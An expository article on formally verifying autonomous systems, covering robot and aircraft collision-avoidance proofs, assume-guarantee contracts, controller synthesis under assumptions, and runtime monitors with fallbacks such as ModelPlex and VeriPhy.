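Now suppose the obstacle moves at 2 m/s although the engineer set V to 1. With the obstacle 2.5 meters away, the program's condition is satisfied, so the robot accelerates. The two collide about 0.7 seconds later, when the robot is still moving at 0.9 m/s. With V = 2, the condition would have required 3.6075 meters. Even braking at once would not have prevented the collision, because that requires a separation of 3 meters. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't apply to an obstacle that moves faster than V.

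Braking power matters just as much. Another version of the model allows for a floor that may be slippery when the robot brakes, even if it had good grip when the robot accelerated. If braking power may drop to half its normal value, the required distance in the original example rises from 2.4575 to 4.61 meters. In both examples, the proof depends heavily on numbers that someone has to measure or guess.

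### Who is to blame for a collision?

No robot can guarantee that nothing will ever hit it, because something faster can always chase it into a corner. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define safety roughly as the robot never being to blame for a collision, and they prove several versions of this property.

| Kind of safety | What the robot guarantees | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
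| Static | it never hits an obstacle | they do not move |
| Passive | it never touches an obstacle while it is moving | they have a known maximum speed |
| Passive friendly | passive safety, and when it stops, obstacles still have room to stop too | they have a known maximum speed, minimum braking power and maximum reaction time |

The condition derived above is for passive safety. Setting V to zero gives the condition for static safety, which in the example requires only 1.3075 meters.

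Passive safety is a weak guarantee, since a robot that stops on a railroad track satisfies it even if a train then hits it. Passive friendly safety rules out some of this behavior by adding to the required separation the distance an obstacle needs to stop, V²/2bₒ + τV, where V is the obstacle's maximum speed, bₒ is its minimum braking power and τ is its maximum reaction time. For obstacles that move at up to 1 m/s, brake at 1 m/s² or more and react within half a second, this adds 1 meter, for a total of 3.4575 meters. The proof shows that an obstacle within these limits has at least one way to stop in time. If the obstacle's driver fails to brake, the collision counts as the driver's fault.

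A fourth version, passive orientation safety, is for robots that cannot see in every direction. The robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see, and it must always be able to stop inside the area it can see. Obstacles that approach from outside this area must avoid the robot.

All four versions take the positions of visible obstacles as given. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) lists this among three assumptions that proofs about physical motion usually share: the system knows where the relevant objects are, at least to within some error; the designer knows what every agent might do in each situation; and the designer has equations accurate enough to predict the effects of those actions. The paper gives the example of a car that must not pass a stop sign. The condition for accelerating is the static condition above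 multiplied by 2b, and it includes the sign's position. A real car isn't given that position and has to work it out from camera images.

A bound on measurement error solves part of this problem. A robot that knows its own position only to within 20 centimeters can keep 20 centimeters more distance, and Mitsch and colleagues proved that this is enough. But the bound does not cover an object that the sensors miss altogether. The glass door that Dennis's robot misses is a problem for this robot too, because the inequality does not include the distance to the door. Modeling motion therefore makes it possible to prove something about collisions, which the first view does not do, but the proof still assumes accurate sensors.

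### Checking an aircraft warning system

Researchers have also applied the method to ACAS X, a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace TCAS on airliners. ACAS X warns pilots of nearby aircraft and can issue 16 vertical instructions, called advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is designed to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

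The designers used a computer instead of writing rules for choosing an advisory. The computer estimated how encounters might unfold and found the choices that best avoid near collisions while seldom disturbing pilots. In flight, ACAS X looks up the resulting scores in an enormous table, and nobody can tell by reading the table whether it is safe.

For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team to check one version of the system. They calculated a "safe region" for each advisory instead of modeling the table itself. A safe region is a set of relative positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a near collision. They proved these regions correct in KeYmaera and then compared them with the advice in the table.

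The proof makes several assumptions:

- **Sensing:** the system knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- **The other aircraft:** it flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- **The pilot's own aircraft:** it does not turn or change its horizontal speed.
- **The pilot:** after a delay of at most five seconds, the pilot obeys the advisory with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, though real pilots sometimes disobey. For advisories that strengthen an earlier one, the limits are three seconds and a third of gravity.

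Suppose an aircraft is in level flight and its pilot immediately obeys the instruction "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Accelerating upward at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches that rate in about three seconds and has gained about 211 feet after ten. A pilot who climbs harder will be higher. The slowest permitted climb therefore gives a lower limit on the aircraft's path, so one calculation covers infinitely many possible flights. Another aircraft is in the safe region if it always stays far enough below or to the side of that limit. To allow for a delayed response, the model lets the pilot first accelerate up or down at as much as a third of gravity.

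Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 points for which the table determines an advisory. Assuming a three-second delay, they found that 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, were counterexamples, where the table's advice was outside the safe region although another advisory would have been inside it. With no delay the figure was 2.4%. The remaining points include situations in which no advisory could be proved to prevent a near collision, so not all of them are safe. The 2.3% figure is also not the chance that ACAS X gives bad advice in flight, because the designers placed the points more densely where an encounter may be dangerous.

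One counterexample shows a serious fault. An aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute toward another that is 1,200 feet higher, 4,000 feet away and descending at the same rate. If neither pilot changes course, the two reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still about 1,800 feet apart horizontally. They are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass each other. But the table's advice is "do not climb". The first aircraft levels off, and the second descends onto it about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to poor estimates of the time until the aircraft would pass each other, and the developers began to improve that part of the system.

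Other counterexamples are less alarming. In one, the system gives no advice although another aircraft is descending from 1,000 feet above and only 150 feet to the side. If the pilot climbs for a second before the system advises a descent, the two aircraft still come within the limits for a near collision, but only at the back edge of those limits, 484 feet apart horizontally. The model also assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second and would have corrected many of its initial choices.

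Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, addressed this limitation by defining "safeable" advisories. An advisory is safeable if a later one, either stronger or in the opposite direction, can still prevent a near collision. The new conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so an advisory that fails them may be harmless. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores but tested only the points stored in the table. In flight, ACAS X blends the scores of neighboring points, and the blend can favor an advisory that is not the best choice at any of those points. The 2015 paper proposes a tool that would flag any region between points that might contain unsafe advice, then divide it into smaller regions and check those, similar to the refinement of cells.

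The assumption that the other aircraft flies straight is hard to defend, because its pilot is also likely to react. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replace the straight path with a game between two pilots who decide independently. The other pilot may change altitude in some of their models and turn in one, always within fixed limits. They prove that under stated conditions the first pilot always has a maneuver that avoids a near collision, whatever the other does. The other aircraft must be less maneuverable than the first, or it could force a collision. Their result is weaker in one respect than the earlier proofs, which cover every way of obeying a safe advisory, because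 it guarantees only that a winning maneuver exists and the pilot still has to choose it.

Jeannin's team constructed the boundaries of its safe regions by hand. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) proposes a way to generate such regions automatically for any convex polygon that moves along a known path in a plane. Automation would make the team's method easier to apply to other vehicles, but someone would still have to supply the path.

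### Is a cautious robot any use?

A robot that never moves satisfies every safety property in this section. Cautious bounds tend to make a robot move less because they assume all the worst cases at once, with the obstacle moving as fast as possible and straight at the robot just after the robot has accelerated.

Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast their robot could pass through a doorway with 25 centimeters of clearance. With A and b both at 2 m/s² and a control period of 0.1 seconds, the limit under static safety is 0.63 m/s. Under passive safety with obstacles that move at up to 2 m/s, the limit is zero, so the robot can never go through the door.

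This happens because the model crudely assigns all obstacles the same maximum speed, so the robot has to treat the door frame as something that might move toward it at 2 m/s. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version in which each obstacle has its own maximum speed. If the frame's is zero and nothing else is nearby, the robot can pass at 0.63 m/s again. However, this version also assumes that the robot can tell door frames from people who are standing still.

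Other refinements require no new assumptions about the obstacles. The basic condition assumes that the robot accelerates as hard as it can, while a refined one uses the acceleration the robot has chosen. The basic condition also ignores steering. A robot that drives at 4 m/s around a circle 2 meters in circumference completes two laps in a second and never gets more than 64 centimeters from where it started, but the basic condition treats it as though it might have gone 4 meters in any direction. A refined condition uses the obstacle's distance from the circle instead. This kind of excess caution is like a false alarm from a coarse cell, and more detailed modeling removes it.

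Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robots can make progress. One robot has to stop within a region around a target, which it can do if it approaches slowly enough for the size of the region. At 0.5 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s² and a control period of 0.1 seconds, a region just over 11 centimeters long is enough. Another robot has to cross an intersection that an obstacle is also crossing. The proof for this robot assumes that the obstacle never drops below some minimum speed, because an obstacle that parked in the intersection could block the robot forever. The robot would still be safe in that case.

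More detail does not remove all the timidity, however. Suppose a car drives at 14 m/s, about 50 kilometers per hour, and can brake at 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds. It needs 2.1 seconds to stop, and in that time a pedestrian walking at 2 m/s can cover 4.2 meters. Even under the refined condition that uses distance from the path, the car would have to slow down for any pedestrian within 4.2 meters of its path. To pass someone standing 1 meter from its path, it would have to slow to 2.8 m/s, about 10 kilometers per hour. Human drivers routinely pass pedestrians on sidewalks at full speed because they expect the pedestrians to stay there.

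The objection is therefore weak for a warehouse robot, which is still useful if it slows down when a person approaches, but strong for a car in a city. The car's designer can accept the low speed or assume that pedestrians do not suddenly step off the sidewalk. That assumption makes the car useful, but the safety proof then depends on how people behave as well as how fast they can walk.

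## Third view: state the assumptions as a contract

A car that passes pedestrians at normal speed relies on them to stay on the sidewalk, which no proof about the car can guarantee. Supporters of the third view accept such assumptions but require engineers to write each one down, make it as weak as possible, and name someone who must discharge it (show that it holds). The usual form is an assume-guarantee contract, which states that a component provides a guarantee whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption.

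An assumption should be explicit so that others can challenge it, and no stronger than necessary, because stronger assumptions fail more often. Brenguier (2016), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, warns that designers who work by hand can make assumptions stronger than they need, which makes their controllers less robust. An assumption should also have an owner, and the reason is clearest in software. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act through software tools, gives the example of a payment recorded as within budget. The record does not establish that the service charged no extra fees, so someone has to answer for the service.

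A contract can also help determine which component is at fault. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), an agent guarantees that it issues refunds only within an authorized limit, assuming that a policy service supplies valid authorization information. If the service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can overpay without breaking its contract. The paper calls a contract compatible if at least one environment satisfies its assumption. Checking compatibility catches contradictory assumptions, which would make any proof that relies on them vacuous.

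Dennis describes contracts for the modules of a search-and-rescue rover. The module that chooses targets assumes nothing. It guarantees that it selects the charging position exactly when the rover needs to recharge, and otherwise the place with the strongest heat signal. From the modules' contracts, Dennis and colleagues derived that if every available plan is too long for the battery, the rover will eventually plan a trip to the charger, unless no route exists. Because the contracts are explicit, a reader can see that the target-choosing module's contract covers all positions, while they had verified its program only for particular ones.

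### The basic rule

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write ⟨A, M, P⟩ for the claim that any system that contains component M and satisfies A also satisfies P. For two components, the simplest assume-guarantee rule is

⟨A, M₁, P⟩ and ⟨true, M₂, A⟩ ⇒ ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩

The symbol ∥ means "running together with", and "true" means no assumption. So if M₁ ensures P whenever A holds, and M₂ always ensures A, the two together always ensure P.

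The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some run of the combined system violates P. M₂ takes part in this run and ensures A in any environment, so the run satisfies A. M₁ also takes part, and every run with M₁ that satisfies A also satisfies P, so this run satisfies P, which contradicts the supposition.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) also proves the converse for communicating programs. If the combined system satisfies P, a suitable A always exists, because M₂ itself can serve as A. Using M₂ saves no work, since the verifier then has to examine M₁ together with all of M₂. The rule is useful when a much simpler A is enough.

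### When two components rely on each other

The rule requires M₂ to ensure A without help from M₁. Often each component relies on the other, and then the reasoning can fail. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows this with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable d into c, the other copies c into d, and both variables start at 0.

Suppose the first program guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and the second guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is. Together they keep both variables at 0. If "always 0" is replaced with "eventually 1", each program still meets its contract, because it copies the other's variable if that variable eventually becomes and stays 1. But together they leave both variables at 0 forever. Two robots at a doorway get stuck for the same reason if each waits for the other to go through first.

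The two cases differ because staying 0 is a safety property, while eventually becoming 1 is a liveness property. For c or d to stop being 0, one program would have to change its variable first, breaking its guarantee while its assumption still held. There is no particular moment at which a program violates "eventually 1", so neither program is the first to fail.

Even for safety, "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds" is too weak a contract. Suppose the first program sets c to 5 and the second copies it. Neither variable is always 0, so both assumptions are false and both programs satisfy their contracts. Abadi and Lamport had used this form in earlier work and replaced it with a stronger one, in which the guarantee must remain true at least one step longer than the assumption. The program that sets c to 5 then breaks its contract. This condition makes circular reasoning about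 safety sound by induction, because if both guarantees have held so far, both also hold at the next step. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) uses a similar induction for controllers that rely on one another.

### Decisions and deadlines in a vehicle platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles in which a person drives the first and the others follow automatically. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) verified the procedure for joining a platoon. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle asks the leader, which orders another vehicle to open a gap. The leader sends its agreement once the gap is open, and the joining vehicle should change lanes only after that.

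Whether this is safe depends on decisions and timing, and neither available tool could check both. AJPF, the model checker for agent programs, cannot handle deadlines and took about 12 hours to check a single vehicle's agent. Uppaal, a model checker for systems with clocks, checked a leader and three followers in less than three seconds, but on a hand-built model that keeps only each agent's inputs and outputs.

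The researchers used AJPF to prove that a vehicle never starts to change lanes if it never believes it has the leader's agreement, and Uppaal to prove that the gap is open whenever a vehicle has received an agreement. A theorem lets them combine the two results. AJPF's environment replaces "the message arrives within three seconds" with "the message eventually arrives", which is an over-approximation. No property involves both beliefs and deadlines, so neither tool needs to cover both.

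Dennis concludes that a vehicle never starts to join unless there is room for it. This conclusion also requires that a vehicle believes it has an agreement only if the leader sent one. The simplified agents in the timed model omit the handling of unrequested agreements. If a stray message reached a real vehicle, the vehicle could change lanes with no gap, and the AJPF result would still hold.

The timing results depend on the assumption that a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds, a spacing adjustment takes 5 to 15, and closing up on the vehicle ahead takes 5 to 15. Kamali and colleagues report that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds, but they describe it as one lane change, one closing-up and two spacing adjustments, which add up to 30 to 70 seconds. Their limits for both joining and leaving would fit if a spacing adjustment took 15 to 25 seconds, so the timed model apparently uses a different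 duration from the text. The verified program also has no procedure for late messages, because AJPF could not verify any property once the researchers added one.

*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds a third kind of reasoning, about the road space each vehicle occupies or intends to occupy.

### Building a controller from its contract

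Synthesis tools construct a program from a specification, rather than checking one that someone has written. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (Kress-Gazit and Torfah, 2019) gives the example of an arbiter that controls access to a shared resource. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant any while an external signal is off. No program can meet both requirements, because the signal might stay off forever. The task becomes possible if the specification assumes □♢on, which means that the signal is on infinitely often.

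Synthesis tools treat the problem as a game between the system and its environment. The system wins if every possible run satisfies

assumptions → guarantees

For specifications in ordinary temporal logic, solving this game can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Many tools therefore use a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", in which assumptions and guarantees may contain only safety conditions and conditions of the form □♢p. Solving the game then takes time that grows only with the square of its size.

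### Winning by breaking the assumption

The formula above is true whenever an assumption is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making an assumption false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares such a controller to a football coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player.

A synthesis tool can produce a controller that satisfies its specification by making the environment assumption false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes an example in which two robots share a maze of six cells. The tool, called slugs, has to build a controller for one robot, which must keep visiting two opposite corners. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the other two corners, so it cannot block the middle forever. The controller that slugs produced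 waits for the other robot to leave its starting corner, then moves into that corner and stays there. The other robot can never return, so the assumption is false and the specification is satisfied, even though the first robot has stopped visiting its own two corners.

GR(1) tools prevent some of this behavior with a rule much like Abadi and Lamport's: the system must keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment breaks a safety assumption. Bloem and colleagues show the limits of this rule with a system that grants requests. The system may assume that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before a grant. If it never grants anything, the environment cannot satisfy both assumptions. When the system must grant each request at the next step, the rule excludes this strategy, because the system misses its deadline before the environment breaks an assumption. But if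 the system only has to grant each request eventually, it has no deadline to miss, so the rule does not exclude the strategy.

A stricter remedy is to limit which formulas count as assumptions. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) accepts a formula only if the environment has a strategy that keeps it true whatever the agent does. "Pedestrians stay on the sidewalk" passes this test if pedestrians can stay there however the car drives. "The traffic behind me keeps moving" fails because the car could block the traffic by parking across the road. The maze assumption also fails. The paper also proves that, under any assumption that passes, an agent can reach its goal exactly when some strategy satisfies the plain formula, so engineers can keep using existing tools.

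Bloem and colleagues call a similar requirement "rather strong", and it rejects the maze assumption even though that assumption is reasonable if the robots cooperate. Majumdar and colleagues keep the assumption and instead require the controller to leave the other robot some way to satisfy it at every point in a run. Their algorithm produces a robot that waits for the other to pass and then goes to its own corner. The algorithm takes longer than ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but its running time still grows with the square of the size of the game.

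Neither remedy determines what a controller does after an assumption fails for some other reason. Bloem and colleagues imagine a flight control system built for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If 100 or more planes arrive, it could stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy the plain formula. They describe methods that make a controller tolerate a limited number of violations, provided it has enough time between them to recover.

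### Computing the weakest assumption

The weakest possible assumption excludes only surroundings in which the component would fail. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such assumptions for an experimental system that steers an airplane along a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate how far the plane is from the center line and which direction it is pointing. A controller uses these estimates to steer left, right or straight ahead. The plane must stay within 8 meters of the center line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

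Nobody can model every image the camera might take, so Păsăreanu and colleagues leave out the camera and the network. They model the controller and the plane's motion as a finite machine with, in the coarsest version, three positions (left, center and right) and three headings. After confirming that the plane is safe if every estimate is correct, they calculate which estimates it can tolerate:

1. Allow any estimate at every step, and mark every state in which the plane breaks a limit as an error.
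2. Work backward, marking each state from which the plane could reach an error before the next estimate arrives.
3. Group the states that the same sequence of observable events can lead to. If one state in a group is an error, mark the whole group as an error.
4. Allow all events that the model never produces, since they need no restriction.
5. Delete the errors. The remaining sequences are the weakest assumption.

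Suppose the plane is on the right side of the taxiway and pointing right, so that only a left turn is safe. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller turn left: the correct one, "center, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight". The assumption allows all three. It is much weaker than the premise in the rescue-robot proof that the sensors were always correct.

A program that monitors the network during operation cannot use this version, because it has no access to the plane's true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second version that refers only to the estimates. The second version is stricter because it must exclude any sequence of estimates that might lead to an error. The machine has 99 states, while this assumption has only seven. With 101 positions instead of three, the machine has 92,709 states, the assumption has 301, and the calculation takes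 about 82 seconds.

Seshia calls the general idea introspective environment modeling. It analyzes the agent and its sensors to find out what the environment must be like for the agent to succeed. The assumptions should also be easy to check during operation. One algorithm finds all the ways the environment can make the agent fail, then forbids moves that lead to failure, at least a chosen number of steps in advance. In a small example, a car must keep another car in sight while a third may block its view. The algorithm found three combinations of moves to forbid, each at least one step before the failure. It works only on roads divided into squares, and Seshia says it is hard to apply to large problems.

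### A driving example worked by hand

Seshia also derives an assumption by hand. An autonomous car with perfect sensors drives at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which might pull out. Lanes are 3 meters wide and cars at most 2 meters, so if every car is in the middle of its lane, a neighbor must move sideways by 1 meter to cause a collision. The autonomous car needs 40 meters to stop, which Seshia says takes 2 seconds. He concludes that the nearest neighbor, A, must move sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next, B, at less than 0.5 m/s. The other cars are beyond the braking distance, so they need no limit.

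But a car that covers 40 meters in 2 seconds has not slowed down. If it brakes evenly to a stop over that distance, it averages 10 m/s and takes 4 seconds, decelerating at 5 m/s². A neighbor's limit is the 1-meter gap divided by the time the autonomous car takes to reach that neighbor. Seshia does not give the neighbors' positions, but his limits fit distances of 20 and 40 meters. The calculation treats the slow cars as not moving forward.

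| Neighbor | Time to reach it at a constant 20 m/s | Resulting limit | Time to reach it while braking | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 20 m ahead | 1 s | 1 m/s | 1.17 s | 0.85 m/s |
| B, 40 m ahead | 2 s | 0.5 m/s | 4 s | 0.25 m/s |

Because of this error, the published limit allows a collision. Suppose B is 36 meters ahead and drifts sideways at 0.4 m/s, within the limit, and the autonomous car brakes as soon as the drift begins. When B enters its path after 2.5 seconds, the autonomous car has covered about 34.4 meters and is still moving at 7.5 m/s. It needs another 5.6 meters to stop but has only 1.6. A monitor that checked the published assumption would report no violation. If the car had not braked, it would have reached B after 1.8 seconds, when B had drifted only 72 centimeters and was not yet in its path. The published limits therefore suit a car that keeps its speed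 rather than one that brakes, as Seshia's does.

This error occurs in a paper about environment assumptions, in an example with perfect sensors and basic physics. It supports Seshia's view that algorithms should derive such assumptions, which he holds because deriving them by hand is tedious even in a case this small. An algorithm that included the braking equation would have found the correct limits, but if an engineer had entered "stops in 2 seconds" as a given, the algorithm could have reproduced the error. The derivation also assumes that neighbors drive in the middle of their lane. If B starts 30 centimeters closer, its limit falls to 0.175 m/s.

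### Assumptions that nobody can establish

Even a correctly derived assumption may be impossible to guarantee. A driver who takes six seconds to move over one 3-meter lane averages 0.5 m/s sideways, twice B's corrected limit. The assumption about B therefore excludes ordinary lane changes, and no one can promise that other drivers will not make one. Published assumptions about road users may make such an assumption more reasonable, but drivers can still violate it.

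The objection is weaker for software. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proposes that the modules used to build an agent's tools come with their own guarantees. Engineers could combine these guarantees to discharge many of a deployment's assumptions, and would have to justify only the rest separately.

In the airplane example, the remaining assumption is the hardest part. Păsăreanu and colleagues call it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy it, so they used 11,108 images to estimate how often the network makes each kind of error, then calculated the chance that it would violate the assumption. For both networks they tested, this chance approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although it grows more slowly for the more accurate one. Even if only one estimate in 10,000 violated the assumption, independently of the others, a network making one estimate per second would have about a 66%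 chance of at least one violation in three hours.

The calculation is still useful because it shows which of the network's errors matter, and the project's industrial partner uses the results to help write requirements for the network. But when even the weakest assumption is too strong, a better analysis of the same controller won't help. The engineer can change the controller, for example by slowing the car to 10 m/s. At that speed, the car stops within 10 meters and needs no assumption about A or B. Otherwise, the assumption remains unproved, and the car needs some way to detect when the assumption fails.

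## Fourth view: check the assumptions while the agent runs

A proof that assumes neighboring cars stay in their lanes is still useful if the autonomous car can notice one leaving its lane and brake in time. Supporters of the fourth view therefore accept a model that may be wrong in some situations. They add a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and reports when a stated condition fails, and a fallback, the simpler behavior an agent switches to when its assumptions no longer hold. This works only if the monitor detects the failure and the fallback can keep the agent safe in the time that remains.

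### From a proof to a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the proved model itself, using the logic in which Platzer's group proved ground robots safe. Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. At least once every ε seconds, a controller reads the level x and sets the flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The tank holds at most m liters. The method has four steps:

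1. Prove the model safe. In the model, the controller may choose any flow from −1 to (m − x)/ε liters per second, and the level then changes at exactly that rate. The upper limit is the flow that would just fill the tank by the latest possible time of the next reading.
2. Ask when the model can explain two successive readings. Suppose the level is x at one reading and x⁺ at the next, t⁺ seconds later, after the controller chose the flow f⁺. The model explains these values if at least one of its runs leads from the first reading to the second.
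3. Reduce that question to arithmetic. A theorem prover simplifies it, discards whatever is always true, and keeps the remaining conditions as the monitor.
4. Check these conditions at every new reading, and switch to the fallback if one fails.

For the tank, the monitor's conditions are

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The monitor in effect completes a proof by checking that these conditions hold in the current run, because the prover cannot show that they hold in every possible run.

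Monitoring the safety property, x ≤ m, would be simpler but would detect a violation only after the tank had overflowed. Writing the conditions by hand is also risky. For example, the model sets its clock to zero at the start of each period, so an engineer might write t⁺ = 0, even though the clock has advanced by the next reading.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the tank starts in a state that the safety proof covers, and every pair of successive readings passes the check, then the level is safe at the latest reading. Each pair that passes corresponds to a step the model allows, so the whole sequence is a run of the model, and the safety proof covers every run. The theorem does not cover what happens after that reading, and it assumes the readings are accurate.

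A real tank would fail this check constantly, because no real level equals x + f⁺t⁺ exactly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build expected errors into the model before deriving the monitor. Suppose a 10-liter tank reads 9 liters and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The exact model allows an inflow of up to 0.5 liters per second. If the reading may be off by 0.1 liters, the real inflow may exceed the chosen one by 10%, and the clock may run 5% slow, the limit falls to 0.39 liters per second. The monitor then tolerates errors of this size, but the tank fills more slowly.

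### Three monitors and a backup

Switching to a fallback follows an older arrangement called Simplex. An unverified complex controller runs the agent in normal operation, and a simple verified controller takes over when necessary. The complex controller can use any method because the monitor checks each command before it takes effect.

Mitsch and Platzer distinguish three monitors. The table shows them applied to the exact model of the 10-liter tank, again with 9 liters in it and 2 seconds between readings.

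| Monitor | What it checks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | whether the proved model allows the command | the command is 0.8 liters per second, but the limit is 0.5 |
| Prediction monitor | whether the system will stay safe until the next reading, even if the physics differs from the model by a stated amount | the command is 0.4 liters per second, but the real flow may be 0.2 higher, so the level could reach 10.2 liters |
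| Model monitor | whether the model can explain the new reading | after a command of 0.4 liters per second, the level is 9.9 liters instead of 9.8 |

The controller and prediction monitors act before the command reaches the valves. If either check fails, the fallback replaces the command while the tank is still in a state that the proof covers.

A failed check by the model monitor is more serious because the real system has departed from the model. The tank with 9.9 liters has not overflowed, but the original proof no longer applies to it. If the command passed the prediction monitor and the real deviation stayed within the stated limit, the fallback at least starts from a safe state. Mitsch and Platzer stress that some limit is necessary. If the flow could differ from the model by any amount, the tank could overflow between two readings whatever the controller did.

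### A test on a small robot

In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended this chain of proofs down to machine code and tested the result on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot with two motors and a laser distance sensor. In their model, the robot may drive at any speed up to V if the nearest obstacle is at least εV away, which is the farthest the robot can travel before its next decision. Otherwise it must stop. The robot's top speed (V) was 25 centimeters per second and each control cycle took at most 220 milliseconds (ε), so the threshold was 5.5 centimeters.

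Computers round numbers, so the program represents each quantity as a range that contains the true value. When the ranges are too wide to settle whether a condition holds, the program treats the check as failed.

The robot started 75 centimeters from an obstacle and drove straight toward it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimeters per second. It was tested with a controller that followed the rule and a deliberately faulty one that accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. The monitor overrode the faulty controller about 4.6 centimeters from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimeters away. In other tests, the robot followed an obstacle that moved away and stopped before reaching one that approached.

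Bohrer and colleagues do not report how many runs they made. The tests are good evidence that the monitors run fast enough on cheap hardware and do not stop the robot needlessly, but they give no failure rate.

The researchers tested what happens when the physical model is wrong by simulating large disturbances and obstacles that behaved maliciously. The monitor detected both. The text reports that the fallback then kept the simulated robot safe, but the caption of the accompanying plot describes collisions caused by the environment. Either way, nothing is guaranteed once the check on the physical model fails, because the verified program exits and returns control to ordinary code, which may attempt a best-effort recovery. The full guarantee therefore covers errors in the controller but not errors in the environment model, which only trigger a warning.

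### Does the monitor check the right thing?

ModelPlex proves that its monitor matches the model. Many monitors have no such proof and may check something slightly different from the assumption in the contract. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that calculates distance traveled from GPS data. Its contract assumes that each line of input contains a time, a latitude and a longitude, within stated ranges and in order of time. But the program receives its input through a standard library that may hide some details, so a monitor inside the program can check only what the library passes on.

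Sokolsky and colleagues compare a version of the program that reads the input one number at a time, ignoring line breaks, with a version that reads one line at a time and takes the first three numbers.

Suppose a new sensor adds altitude to each line. The first version reads the altitude as the next line's timestamp, and that timestamp as a latitude. Some of these values will probably be out of range or out of order, so its monitor raises repeated alarms. The second version ignores the extra number and works correctly.

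If the line breaks disappear, the first version is unaffected, but the second treats the whole file as one line, reads a single point and calculates the wrong distance. Its monitor raises no alarm, because that one point looks normal.

The researchers propose verifying each monitor before anyone uses it, by checking that no input that satisfies the contract can trigger an alarm. Both monitors pass, including the one that misses the lost line breaks, because this check rules out false alarms but not missed violations. To find missed violations, an engineer has to look for inputs that break the contract but satisfy the monitor. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest this comparison, but they expect it to be harder to determine which of those inputs do harm. In this example, a stronger assumption would solve the problem. If the file had to end with the number of points it contains, the monitor could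 detect that some were missing.

### Changing the plan instead of stopping

A robot that stops whenever an assumption fails may never finish its work. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (Meng and Kress-Gazit, 2024) describes a system that revises the assumption and continues. First, the synthesis tool slugs constructs a plan from the task, the robot's skills and the assumptions. Then, at each step, a logic solver checks whether the previous situation, the robot's action and the new situation together violate any assumption.

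If they do, the robot interrupts what it is doing, and the software adds the observed event to the assumption as an exception. It then tries to make a new plan from the current situation. If none exists, it searches for new skills that would make one possible, such as a different route, and a motion planner works out how to perform them.

Meng and Kress-Gazit demonstrated the system in a single run. A wheeled robot with an arm had to carry a cup to one table when the cup was full and to another when it was empty. Three assumptions failed during the run, and the robot recovered each time.

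| What happened | How the robot recovered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A stone, assumed never to move, took the spot where the robot was about to put a block | put the block somewhere else | 17.5 s |
| The full cup became empty while the robot was carrying it | returned it to the first table by a new route | 12.5 s |
| A cone, assumed never to move, blocked the robot's path | took a new route around it | 98.1 s |

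Almost all of this time went into the search for new skills, which chooses its candidates partly at random. Checking and revising the assumption took about half a second.

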